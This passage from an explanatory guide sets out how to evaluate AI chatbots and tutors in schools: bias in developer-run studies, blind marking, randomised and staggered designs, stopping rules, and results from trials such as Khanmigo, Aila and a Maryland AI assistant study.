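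Bias of this sort also appears in larger studies. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used studies from the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government database, to compare evaluations that a programme's developer had conducted or paid for with independent evaluations of the same programme. The developers' studies reported effects 1.7 times as large on average. Because the comparison is within programmes, the difference cannot be explained by developers having better products.

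Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing results unpublished. An independent researcher usually has to report to a funder whatever the results, while a company can choose not to publish. Kappan, an education magazine, mentions other reasons developers' studies may show better results, such as developers leaving out students who are unlikely to benefit and writing their own tests.

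The Colleague AI report has nine authors, four of them company employees. US federal grants supported the work, and the first page lists everyone's employer. The report's findings cannot be divided by 1.7, because that figure is an average for effect sizes and the pilot did not measure any. The company's involvement is a reason for an outsider to repeat the favourable parts. The unfavourable parts, such as marks out of 20 on a 10-point assessment, are easier to believe because the company had no motive to invent them.

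Small studies and studies that use the experimenters' own tests also tend to find larger effects. In HuffPost's *Experiments*, Robert Slavin describes a review of 645 studies that he and Alan Cheung did. The average effect was 0.38 in studies with 100 students or fewer and 0.11 in those with at least 3,000. Cheung and Slavin also report, in their 2016 journal article on the review, that effects were roughly twice as large on tests the experimenters had made as on independent ones. Small studies may test different programmes from large ones, so size may not explain the whole gap. But a class of 25 taking a test its own teacher wrote is the kind of study in which large effects are common and often shrink.

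A later review, which EdCentral summarises, sorted 1,553 effect sizes from 373 studies by who had made the test, and again found larger effects on tests from people with a possible stake in the programme. Bias isn't the whole explanation, partly because a team's own test is usually narrow. Sims, Anders and colleagues, in *Experimental education research*, give median effects of 0.17 on narrow tests and 0.10 on broad ones. The equations team can keep its ten equations and add five questions from an exam board's past papers. If students improve on the ten but not the five, the team has taught a narrow skill, which may have been its aim.

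Outside scoring deals with the bias in marking, and for 50 test papers it goes like this:

1. Before the lessons, the team writes the marking scheme and tries it on a few old papers.
2. After the last cycle, someone who will not do any marking replaces names with codes, covers the dates and shuffles the October papers in with the March ones.
3. Two teachers from outside the project each mark all the papers.
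4. They discuss any large disagreements while they still do not know which class a paper came from.
5. Only then does the team match the codes to the classes.

At three minutes a paper, this takes each marker two and a half hours. Hiding the version is harder when markers are judging chats, because the chatbot's lines often reveal it. If the judgment doesn't depend on those lines, the markers can read only what the student typed.

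### Novelty and extra help

Students may work harder for a few lessons because the chatbot is new. They may also work harder because a researcher is in the room. People often call this second possibility the Hawthorne effect, after experiments at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, but Jones (1992) concluded that the original studies contain little clear evidence of it.

Macefield (2007) describes another explanation of the factory results, by the researcher Parsons. The workers did not normally hear how productive they were from day to day, but during the experiments they did, so they could learn from the feedback and set themselves targets. Similarly, if a team studying a chatbot tests students every week and tells them their scores, the feedback alone may raise scores. The comparison class should therefore take the same tests and get its results in the same way.

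The effect of novelty should fade, so the team can look for it by comparing early lessons with late ones. If 80% of students write a first step in lesson two and 45% do in lesson ten, the early figure was partly due to enthusiasm. A two-week cycle is too short to show this, so at least one version should stay in use for half a term. Results can also improve over time as students and teachers get better at using the tool.

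Extra help from researchers is easy to overlook because it feels like part of running the study. Teachers in the Colleague AI pilot had weekly online meetings with the research team, including live troubleshooting sessions. A school that buys the product will not get that help. The equations team should log all the help it gives, however small, with entries such as "14 October, reset four passwords, 10 minutes" or "suggested that the teacher pause the class". It can then run the last cycle without that help and see what changes. If the first-step rule works only when a researcher is there to explain it, the researcher is one of the design features and belongs on the conjecture map.

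### Testing two versions in one class

To find out whether the new instructions made a difference, the team can give them to a randomly chosen half of each class. Both halves then have the same teacher, model and worksheet, on the same day, so none of these can explain a difference between them.

1. Choose one difference to test, such as whether the chatbot insists on a first step, and keep everything else in the two versions the same.
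2. Choose an outcome that the new version does not force. If the chatbot gives no hints until the student types a line of algebra, counting typed lines proves nothing. The team could instead count how many students write a correct first step on paper, in a new problem, with the chatbot closed.
3. Have a computer shuffle each class's code numbers and give the old version to half and the new version to the rest. Neither the teacher nor the students should choose.
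4. Run the lessons without changing either version.
5. Compare the students as chance assigned them, including those who hardly used the chatbot.

Suppose 12 of 30 students with the old version write a correct first step, compared with 24 of 30 with the new one. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the team can have a computer pool the 60 results and split them at random into two groups of 30, thousands of times. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear in only about 3 of every 1,000 splits, so the new instructions very probably helped. The size of the improvement is less certain, with a plausible range of about 17 to 63 percentage points.

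A sample of this size would rarely be large enough to detect an effect on test scores, so small experiments within a cycle are most useful for testing the middle links of a conjecture map.

Someone in the room needs to watch for students reading their neighbours' hints, because this would make the two halves look more alike than they should. The team can also ask students afterwards whether they noticed any difference.

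The same approach can separate two changes. Chance gives each of 60 students either the old or the new instructions and, independently, either the old or the new worksheet. The average scores might look like this:

| | Old worksheet | New worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| **Old instructions** | 60 | 66 |
| **New instructions** | 61 | 68 |

The new instructions add one point with the old worksheet and two with the new one, an average of 1.5. The new worksheet adds six or seven points, an average of 6.5. So most of the improvement from 60 to 68 seems to come from the new worksheet. But the margin of error on each average is about ten points either way, so the team would need roughly four times as many students to be fairly sure that the worksheet had helped at all. The original comparison between October and March would have left just as much uncertainty, but the team would not have known it.

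### Staggering the start

When a whole class has to use the tool together, the team can start different classes at different times. The team chooses the order at random and gives every class the same short tests on the same dates. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a standard textbook on experiments, call this design "switching replications" when a group that has been waiting later gets the tool.

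| Class | Starts the chatbot | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After test 1 | 60 | 67 | 68 | 70 |
| B | After test 2 | 58 | 59 | 66 | 68 |
| C | After test 3 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 70 |

In this invented example, class A's score rises by seven points between the first two tests, while B and C, which haven't started using the tool, each rise by one. Then B starts and rises by seven, while C again rises by one. If the supplier had improved the model after test 2, A should have jumped along with B. If test 3 had been easier, C would have jumped too. C's jump after it starts is the least informative, because no class is still waiting to serve as a comparison.

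With only three classes, even a pattern this clear could be a coincidence. The classes could have started in six orders. If something else was always going to make A, B and C jump at those times, there was a 1 in 6 chance that the randomly chosen order would match the jumps and make the chatbot look responsible. With five classes, that chance falls to 1 in 120.

Staggering the starts gives every class the chatbot eventually, which parents and teachers tend to prefer, and lets one researcher help each class begin. However, if one teacher takes all three classes, that teacher will have had the most practice with the lesson by the time class C starts. The team also has to keep the design unchanged until class C has finished its first weeks, or record that C used a different tool.

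### Agreeing in advance when to give up

In *The Growing Utilization of Design-Based Research*, Dede (2005) describes three options for a team whose design fails because teachers lack a skill it requires. The team can change the design to depend less on the teacher, make training part of the design, or abandon the design if most teachers are unlikely to acquire the skill in the foreseeable future. He distinguishes a design from its "conditions for success", using the example of an antibiotic, which is powerful but does nothing for people who rub it on their skin or take all the pills at once.

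This separation is useful, but it can also protect a bad design indefinitely, because the conditions are never quite right. For the equations chatbot, the teachers and the researcher might therefore agree on these rules before the first lesson:

- The team can revise the first-step feature three times. If fewer than half of students then write a step of their own in an ordinary lesson, it drops the feature.
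- The team can set aside one lesson because of poor enactment, and only if someone recorded the reason before seeing any scores.
- If students still need a researcher in the room after the third revision, the team counts that as a failure.
- A teacher from outside the project checks the figures and says whether the team has met its own rules.

Rules based on test scores need more care. Suppose a chatbot truly raises scores by 0.19 standard deviations, the average that Contractor and Reyes calculated from earlier experiments. A team tests it in three classes of 30, randomly assigning students within each class to use it or not, and drops it if the chatbot group scores lower on average. The team will drop this useful tool about one time in six. Under the same rule, it would keep a tool that has no effect half the time.

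If a school drops the chatbot, the worksheet may still be worth keeping, and a dated account of three failed revisions could save another school a term of work.

### Do experiments change the method?

Easterday and colleagues describe design research as a process that contains other methods, which a team picks to suit the stage it has reached. A researcher might interview teachers while trying to understand the problem, observe how a prototype works in class, and later run a randomised trial. On that view, a study can use random assignment and keep the tool unchanged during a trial and still be design research, though some design researchers would say that these steps turn their method into something else.

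Sims and colleagues separate experiments that test a theory from those that help someone decide what to buy. To test a theory, researchers need to know the direction of an effect, and they can use a convenient group of students and a test that closely matches the idea. As an example, Sims and colleagues cite a study in which Hodds and colleagues trained undergraduates to explain each step of a mathematical proof to themselves. Those students scored 0.95 standard deviations higher on a comprehension test the researchers had written. The result supports the theory that self-explanation helps, but it does not show that the training is better than other ways of teaching proof, or worth its cost.

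An experiment inside a design cycle nearly always tests a theory. If a chatbot that requires students to take a first step outperforms a version that does not, the team has learned something about first steps that may still apply after both versions are replaced, but it still does not know whether a school should pay for the chatbot.

Design research can also help experiments explain their results. According to *Social experiments* (2019), an experiment describes the consequences of a cause but does not by itself explain how they came about. Researchers can make it more explanatory by also measuring the mediating processes, which a team with a conjecture map already does.

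Teachers have less freedom during an experiment than in an ordinary cycle. In an ordinary cycle, a teacher who sees the strict chatbot annoying a student can tell them to skip the first step. In an experiment, each exception like this blurs the difference between the versions, and a teacher who has agreed to share decisions about the tool may resent having to hold back. The team should keep its experiments short, perhaps two or three lessons, and agree beforehand on when the teacher will step in anyway. It should also expect to run only a few, because an experiment can compare only versions someone has already thought of, and most ideas for better ones come from lessons in which the teacher was free to improvise.

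## Moving to a controlled trial and to other schools

At some point the equations team has to stop revising its chatbot and find out whether it raises scores in schools that had no part in designing it. A controlled trial can answer this, but only for the version tested, and trials are expensive. A trial in England of a lesson-planning assistant, described below, had a grant of £433,589, or about £930 for each teacher who took part.

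### When to stop revising

A team can end its design cycles when four conditions hold. The thresholds here suit the equations class, and another team would set its own.

| Condition | How the equations team could check it |
|---|---|
| Teachers use the tool steadily without research staff | Three teachers from outside the project teach the lessons for half a term with only a written guide |
| No serious error is still open | The team has repaired every fault that could harm or badly mislead a student, and has tested each repair |
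| The mediating process happens in most classes | In four classes out of five, at least half the students write a step of their own before the first hint |
| The team can freeze a version | The supplier will keep the same model until the last test, and the instructions, worksheets and guide are final |

The Colleague AI pilot could not have met the first condition, because its teachers had weekly meetings with the research team. For the second, the team should keep a list of the faults it has decided to accept. It can go ahead if the chatbot is sometimes wordy, but if the chatbot sometimes marks correct algebra as wrong, the team needs to fix that first.

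If the supplier won't promise to keep the model, the team can decide beforehand what will count as the same tool. For example, it might accept a new model that, on the weekly test messages, gives away the answer no more often than the old one did.

A chatbot that meets all four conditions may still not help students learn. But if a trial finds no gain, the team can be fairly sure that the idea is at fault, because it has already ruled out an unfinished tool and improper use as explanations.

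### The cost of starting too early or too late

If a trial starts while the tool is unfinished and finds no effect, people may drop a good idea because of a bad version of it, and the schools that took part may not volunteer again. Waiting too long is also a problem, because schools will have stopped using the tested model by the time the trial produces a sound result.

A large American trial ran into both problems. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor that the non-profit Khan Academy added to its practice website in 2023. Khanmigo asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. The trial took place in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over the school years 2024–25 and 2025–26. In each school, one or two of the three grades were chosen at random. Students in those grades who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy with Khanmigo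 during their daily remedial sessions. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which in most schools included other practice software without a chatbot.

In the first year, the effect on a standard mathematics test was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In the second year, when students practised more, it was 0.08. The difference between the years could be due to chance, but a trial that ended after one year would have shown no detectable effect.

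The tool also changed during the trial. Until January 2026, students had to click to open Khanmigo. Khan Academy then made it open by itself. Oreopoulos and Low's message records show no detectable change in how often students wrote to Khanmigo after that, so this change probably doesn't matter to the result. A bigger redesign reached school districts after the trial's lessons had ended. The results, which came out in August 2026, therefore describe a version of the tutor that students no longer use, and they can't show what the redesign did.

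Khan Academy also ran its own product tests from October 2025 to April 2026. It discarded changes that did not help and reports an improvement of six percentage points. A company can repeat tests like these as fast as it changes the tool. But the company chooses the measure and takes it from practice sessions, so schools still need a trial to find out what students know at the end of a year.

The four conditions are meant for a team that still controls who gets its tool. Schools were already using Khanmigo, so delaying the trial would not have protected anyone from an unfinished version.

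### Aila, the English lesson planner

Aila is a free AI assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-backed provider of teaching resources in England. A teacher chooses a year group, subject and topic. Aila suggests a learning objective and activities, and the teacher refines the plan.

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Does using Aila … reduce the time teachers spend planning lessons?* gives the results of a ten-week trial in autumn 2025. The foundation, a charity, paid for the trial, and the National Foundation for Educational Research carried it out. The foundation reports that 464 teachers of seven- to eleven-year-olds took part, in 108 schools. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of teachers to use Aila and told the comparison group to avoid it, though that group could use any other AI tool. Teachers recorded their planning time in weekly diaries.

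Teachers in the Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on planning, 49 minutes (about a quarter) less than the three hours and 19 minutes the others spent. Their lesson materials were no worse. Storer's *Schools wanted for AI lesson planning trial* describes the plan for an independent panel to judge the materials without knowing whether a teacher had used AI.

The trial showed that offering Aila to primary teachers, on top of any AI they already had, reduced their reported planning time without a visible loss of quality. It did not measure what pupils learned. It also excluded schools that were already encouraging the use of Aila, according to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*.

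Because the comparison group could use other AI, the trial doesn't show how much time AI saves compared with no AI. The English trial of ChatGPT mentioned earlier came closer to measuring this. In the Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, science teachers in 68 secondary schools either used ChatGPT with a guide or planned without generative AI. The ChatGPT group spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning and the other group 81.5, according to Tes, an English education magazine. These results don't show whether ChatGPT or Aila is better. ChatGPT saved 31% of planning time and Aila 24%, but Aila was compared with planning in which teachers could use tools like ChatGPT. Aila saved about twice as many minutes, but the ChatGPT trial counted only science lessons for two year groups.

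### What the diaries, interviews and visits added

The diaries also recorded how often teachers used Aila, and the researchers interviewed teachers and visited schools. In the Aila group, 81% of teachers used the tool at least once. In an average week, though, they used it for only about 7% of lessons, and use fell over the ten weeks. Aila is mainly for planning lessons from scratch, which teachers seldom needed to do because they already had plans to adapt. Many preferred other AI tools. Fewer than one in five felt that Aila had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning. Newer teachers and those less sure of their subject benefited most.

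Hills and Henkel (2026) say in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* that the entire saving came from that 7% of lessons. If a primary teacher gives 25 lessons a week, 7% is fewer than two lessons, so Aila would have to save about 28 minutes on each. The comparison group spent only about eight minutes on an average lesson. The claim could still be true if teachers used Aila only for the few lessons that would otherwise have taken them more than half an hour, as a lesson planned from scratch easily might.

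Another possible explanation is that some teachers in the Aila group wrote down less time because they expected to save it, since teachers knew which group they were in and kept their own diaries. Teachers who used Aila more did save more time, which supports the first explanation, but they chose how much to use it. Having a few teachers time individual lessons could help settle the matter.

If five teachers had kept a diary for a fortnight, Oak would have had a good idea of how rarely teachers plan from scratch, without needing a trial of 464 people. A team also has to be careful about what it counts. If the readiness condition had been that teachers use Aila for most lessons, Oak would have held back a tool that saves time. The sensible measure is how often teachers open Aila when they plan a lesson from scratch.

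### Students whose teachers had an assistant

The Turkish study of 193 teachers did measure effects on students. Barshay (2026) reports the results in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, an article for The Hechinger Report, an American education news site. For ten weeks, randomly chosen teachers had access to a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used mostly for lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students found lessons slightly less enjoyable, interesting and important than other students did. Average scores on external exams did not change. But when a teacher's students already had low marks before the experiment, both their scores and their confidence fell.

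This result suggests a risk that the Aila figures don't show. In England, the teachers who saved the most time were new or unsure of their subject. If they resemble the Turkish teachers whose students did worse, their pupils could do worse too. This is a guess, because a new teacher isn't necessarily a weak one, and the Turkish students were older and had a different tool.

The researchers did not watch lessons or examine the materials that teachers made with AI. Sungu, the lead researcher, suspects that stronger teachers edit the AI's output while weaker ones use it unchanged. A design team could check this by collecting each AI draft and the version that students received, and by sitting in on a dozen lessons. With both kinds of evidence, a school would know whether to withdraw the assistant or teach teachers to edit its drafts.

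### How many trials there are to learn from

Schools have few good trials of AI tools to rely on. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) searched a Stanford collection that held more than 800 papers on AI and schools in October 2025. A language model picked out likely candidates, and people then checked them. Only 20 papers had strong evidence that an AI tool caused a result, and none of these involved students in American schools. Students generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they worked alone. Tools designed to guide students looked more promising than general chatbots. Many of the studies were short, some only 20 minutes long.

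The number of such papers is growing quickly. The November update to *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, counts 52, and five of the new ones tested tools for students in American schools. The update still warns against applying the findings to American schools in general.

Apfel reports in *Study* that only one of ten vendors of teaching materials supplied outside evidence that its AI features improved learning. A publisher may have good evidence that a reading course works but none for the chatbot it later added to the course.

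Accelerate, an American non-profit, set out to fill part of the gap. Its *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) describes independent evaluations that followed about 21,000 students in fourteen states during 2025–26. The companies and school districts agreed to take part before they knew the results, and Accelerate promised to publish a summary of every study, including the disappointing ones.

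The evaluations compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not. This is quicker to arrange than a randomised trial but leaves more room for other explanations. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) evaluates LitLab, which listens to young children read aloud, scores their accuracy and speed, and shows the teacher the results. It covers children in the first three years of school, in nine Arkansas elementary schools. Those whose teachers used LitLab scored higher on the state literacy test than similar children who did not use it, by the equivalent of two to three months of reading growth. Accelerate calls this a large effect for a short period and says it needs further study. Teachers were not randomly assigned to use LitLab, and those who take up a new reading tool may also do other things to help children read.

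*AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (Tes, December 2026) reported a study in which AI tutors taught mathematics less well than human teachers, and one tool struggled to give good feedback. The British government is planning AI tutors for disadvantaged students. The result is a strong argument against giving an AI tutor to a student who could have had a human one, but the study would need a different comparison group to show whether AI helps students who would otherwise have no tutor.

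### One researcher, opposite results

In October 2026, Jing Liu of the University of Maryland released two studies of AI tutors together, one encouraging and one not. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes both.

Another of Accelerate's evaluations was encouraging. It covered Goblins, a mathematics practice website where teachers set the problems and an AI tutor helps students through text, speech and a shared whiteboard. About 6,000 middle-school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

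In the other study, 15 of 30 Maryland professors were randomly assigned to add an AI assistant to their courses in autumn 2025, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. The assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades. The university's provost had asked for the study before giving the tool to all 40,000 students. The tool appears to be the Virtual Study Assistant, which the university built, according to EDUCAUSE's *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think* (2026).

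AI tutors may suit younger students, or they may work when teachers set the problems, but the difference in whom the studies compared could also have produced the opposite results by itself. The Arizona study compared students who used the tutor regularly with students who did not. Keen students do more practice problems and also tend to improve more, so even a tutor that taught nothing could have appeared to help. The Maryland study compared whole courses, including students who ignored the assistant, and the professors did not choose which group they were in. If Liu had compared frequent and infrequent users at Maryland, the assistant might have appeared to help there too.

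The Maryland result is therefore better evidence about the tool it tested, though the size of the harm is uncertain because the study included only 30 professors. The Arizona result is a reason to run a trial, which Accelerate hopes to do.

How much students used Goblins also depends on the measure. Half of them solved two problems a week, which is impressive for educational software, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more usual target. Barshay notes that ASSISTments, an older website on which teachers also set problems and students get instant feedback, had strong results with small amounts of practice. If brief practice with instant feedback explains the Arizona scores, another school could copy the routine without buying an AI tutor.

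### Principles with their conditions attached

A trial gives a school an average effect, but the effects above varied considerably between groups of students. In Turkey, average exam scores did not change, but students of the lower-performing teachers did worse. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that most students in a trial of Gemini's Guided Learning mode in Sierra Leone benefited, but that those who started with stronger mathematics gained most. A headteacher whose students are mostly behind would want to know about these differences first.

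Design research can offer a different kind of result, which is a principle that says what to do, for whom, and what has to be in place. The equations team might write its principle like this, using the small experiment from its last cycle:

| Part of the principle | What the equations team writes |
|---|---|
| What to do | Have the chatbot wait for a line of the student's own algebra before it gives a hint |
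| For whom | Fourteen-year-olds practising equations that their teacher has already taught |
| Why it should help | A student who has written a step can compare it with the hint |
| What has to be in place | A worksheet that asks for working, and a teacher who tells the class that a wrong first line is fine |
| Where it failed | Homework the night before the deadline, when students typed any line to get the hint |
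| Evidence so far | 24 of 30 students wrote a correct first step on paper, compared with 12 of 30 using the old version; no evidence about test scores |

A teacher elsewhere can check most of these rows before using the chatbot. For example, the principle doesn't apply if the class has not yet learned to solve equations, and the teacher could not have learned that from an effect size of 0.1 measured at another school.

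The row for failures is the one that authors are most likely to leave out, and the one a new school needs most.

### Has a principle held in a new school?

Principles are useful to other schools only if they hold with different students and a newer model. The most tested principle is that an AI tutor should guide students rather than give them answers. In the Turkish experiment with GPT Tutor, guidance prevented the harm an ordinary chatbot caused, but it did not raise exam scores.

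Khanmigo applied the same principle in another country, with younger students and for two years. Students with access gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and the whole programme cost about $15 per student per year. The practice itself, rather than the AI tutor's guidance, could explain the whole gain. Students gained 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor had found 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classes that used their practice time best.

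The message records from the second year show why the tutor may have added so little. Almost all students (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages looked like this:

| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of the tutor's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
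| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off the task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

Some of the bare answers were probably appropriate replies to the tutor's short questions. Even so, students seldom asked for help when they were stuck, and hints can't help a student who never sees them. The principle was missing a condition, because guidance may help only students who ask for it or have to respond to it, and most of these students did neither.

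A companion experiment in the same district tested one such condition. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues gave more than 6,000 middle-school students practice software with or without an AI tutor. The researchers also randomly assigned whether students had to master one kind of problem before moving on to the next. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. On a test a week later, the results were most encouraging for students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule. Their gains were mostly on material they had practised and were only marginally significant, so they may be due to chance. This is still the kind of test that a principle needs, because the researchers varied a condition and measured its effect.

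Adding human tutors to learning software has had mixed results. *Improving Student Learning with Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring* (2023) describes a trial in which human tutors supported students using mathematics software in three low-income middle schools, with 125, 385 and 75 students. It found positive effects, mainly on how much students used the software and how many skills they mastered. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomised trials of a similar idea with younger children and an AI reading tutor. The human tutors' job was to keep the children engaged, not to teach them. Nearly half the children without a human tutor never used the software, and the rest averaged only two to five minutes a week. Having a human tutor added one to four minutes a week, which did not raise achievement. The arrangements differed in subject, age and what the human tutors did, and the principle that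 people should support the software is too vague to show which of these differences matters.

In LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who leads the National Student Support Accelerator, says the biggest finding so far is very low take-up. A design team is well placed to work on that problem because it can watch what students do when they get stuck.

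Better tests of guidance are planned. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials in English secondary schools for spring and summer 2027. In one, students aged 14 and 15 will revise science with a guided version of Copilot or Gemini, with the standard version, or without AI, and take a test on their own one to two weeks later. Comparing the guided and standard versions should show what the guidance adds, in a subject that neither the Turkish nor the Tennessee researchers studied. A similar trial for college teachers, described in the foundation's *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend on lesson planning*, will randomly assign some departments a short guide to using Copilot and let the others use whatever AI they like. If the guide helps, some of its advice may still be useful after Microsoft changes the product.

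Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) says that the company, which has tested its mathematics tutor in British classrooms, will test it for a year in middle schools in two American districts. The trial will be a useful check on whether a result holds in another country, although the tutor will also have changed.

None of the finished studies took a principle from a design project, with its conditions written down, and tried it unchanged in a new school. The trials of guided tutors come closest. They suggest that it is easy to give a new tutor the same instructions but much harder to get new students to respond the same way. A school that wants to borrow the first-step rule should begin with a couple of lessons using its own chatbot and count how many students write a real line of algebra before asking for help. If few do, the teacher can look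 at the worksheet and the instructions first, and the school can put off deciding on a larger trial.
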